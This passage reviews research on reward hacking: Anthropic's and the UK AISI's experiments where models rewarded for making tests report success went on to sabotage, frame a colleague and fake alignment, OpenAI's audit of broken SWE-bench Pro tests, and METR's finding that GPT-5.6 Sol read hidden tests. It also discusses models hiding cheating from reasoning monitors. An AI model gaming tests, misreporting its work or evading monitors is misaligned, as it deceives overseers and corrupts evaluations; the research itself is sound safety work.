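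OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that mentioned the creatures. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit. The account does not cover any model trained without the reward, so it lacks the most direct test of the explanation. Its evidence is still stronger than that in the account of GPT-4o, because OpenAI examined how one specific reward scored the unwanted trait.

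### Reward hacking in production environments

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) examines a more serious possibility, that learning to cheat on coding tasks could make a model behave badly elsewhere. This Anthropic study used coding environments from the company's production training. Each environment consists of a task and the software that runs and scores the model's attempts. The researchers trained the models for the study, so the work is closer to a controlled experiment than to a record of a released product.

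*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 reproduction by Golechha, Black and Bloom from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the design of Anthropic's original experiment. Anthropic's team gave models knowledge of ways to make the tests report success without solving the problem, either by describing these methods in the prompt or by training a pretrained model on synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, that discussed them. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks in environments where the methods worked.

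The models learned to use the hacks and then showed misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests, including sabotage, cooperation with malicious users, and faking agreement with their training goals. Anthropic's team reports that training on the documents alone didn't raise the misalignment score, which suggests that the misalignment came from reinforcement learning that rewarded the hacks. Misalignment fell when the team prevented the hacks, used a wider range of prompts in safety training, or told the model during training that the hack was acceptable in that setting, a method called inoculation prompting.

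The study tests what happens once a model knows of a hack and earns reward for using it. Because the models were told about the hacks beforehand, the study can't establish how often ordinary production training leads a model to discover such hacks by itself. Such prior knowledge is plausible in practice, since Golechha and colleagues point out that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in ordinary pretraining data, and may have done so already.

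Outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so the AISI team rebuilt the experiment with open models. It used two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss models (20 and 120 billion). The team chose programming problems hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would solve only about 5% of them. A response earned 1 point for putting its reasoning between the right tags, and 4 more if it also passed the tests. A hack could therefore earn the same 5 points as a real solution, and was much easier to produce on problems this hard.

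Reward hacking was fairly easy to reproduce in models that knew how to do it. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. When the description came from synthetic documents instead of the prompt, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither gpt-oss model did.

The misalignment was much less consistent. The AISI team averaged the share of misaligned responses over six tests. The table covers the runs in which a model learned to hack from the documents, two per model. The last column is derived from the others.

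| Run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion, run 1 | 12.8% | 65.0% | 2.4% |
| Olmo, 7 billion, run 2 | 10.0% | 39.0% | 4.2% |
| Olmo, 32 billion, run 1 | 6.3% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| Olmo, 32 billion, run 2 | 5.7% | 15.0% | 3.8% |

The test of whether the model would frame a colleague accounts for most of the average in three of the four runs. The team also trained comparison models in the same way but with the hacks disabled, to separate the effect of hacking from that of reinforcement learning in general. The 32-billion-parameter model was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The increase was less clear for the 7-billion-parameter model because its comparison model had also become slightly more misaligned.

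The AISI team also found that training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised the score in the larger Olmo model and the larger gpt-oss model, contrary to Anthropic's report. In at least those two models, some of the final misalignment may come from training on documents about reward hacking rather than from being rewarded for it.

The AISI reproduction used different models, tasks and training from Anthropic's. The AISI team also replaced the original graders with a stricter one after finding that they had marked confused or garbled answers from open models as misaligned. Because of these differences, its percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's, and its results don't refute them. The team suggests that its models may have memorised the few available hacks instead of learning a general habit of cheating. The reproduction supports the claim that rewarded hacking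 can spread into other misbehaviour, but not that it reliably does.

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model hacked at similar rates in two runs, one with no KL penalty and one with β at 0.02. Unexpectedly, the model trained with the penalty more often tried to solve the problem properly in its reasoning and then used the hack anyway. This may be because the reasoning takes up most of the tokens, so the penalty discourages changes to it, while a short hack at the end adds little to the penalty and earns the full reward. With so few runs the result is tentative, but it is a reason not to assume that a model which stays close to its starting point is easier to monitor.

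### Faulty tests in a coding benchmark

Anthropic's environments contained deliberate weaknesses. Program-based graders can also be wrong by accident, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of how often this happens in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model has to change a real software project so that hidden tests pass. The audit covers evaluation, not training, so the error rate it gives isn't the error rate of anyone's reward function.

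OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks in a coding benchmark. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspect, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

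These faults make some scores too low and others too high. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions never mention, such as a particular way of implementing a feature. Some instructions omit a requirement or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers judged inadequate tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. Such tests are probably easy to overlook, because a wrong solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

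People reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the estimate could miss faults in the other 445. The estimate also depends on what counts as broken, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer because it reports its own models' results on such benchmarks. But the audit reversed OpenAI's own advice from February, when *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark with similar problems.

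The highest score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%. At least 10.3 points must then come from broken tasks, so the best model passed at least a third of them. The audit doesn't establish how, but weak tests, lucky guesses at unstated requirements, and solutions seen in pretraining could each explain some of these passes.

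Similar faults could affect training, since developers build training tasks from the same kind of material. Z.ai, for example, collects problem reports from real software projects and the code changes that resolved them, then filters them with rules and language models. If 30% of the training tasks were faulty, the harm to a policy could vary widely with the kind of fault. If a test rejects every attempt in a group, the task only wastes computing time. If a test accepts incomplete solutions, it rewards them as much as complete ones. If a test requires an unstated detail, it rewards whichever attempts happen to include it.

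### Three results for one model

Even when the tests are sound, an evaluator has to decide how to score a model that cheats. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, again after training had finished.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In some attempts, it obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

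The table gives METR's estimates under three ways of scoring these attempts. The last column applies the same rules to ten invented attempts at a long task: three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating.

| Cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval | Success rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30% |
| No attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 50% |
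| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | 70% |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overestimates its ability if it couldn't have. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a model this capable. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

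METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. Some of those benchmark results came from OpenAI, which also had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

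The evaluation doesn't show why the model cheated. Rewards in training may have encouraged it, but METR also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. METR was reassured that OpenAI doesn't train against the model's written reasoning. If developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it could earn a higher reward either by cheating less or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. METR warns that a fall in detected misbehaviour in later models could mean that they have learned to evade detection, and that checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
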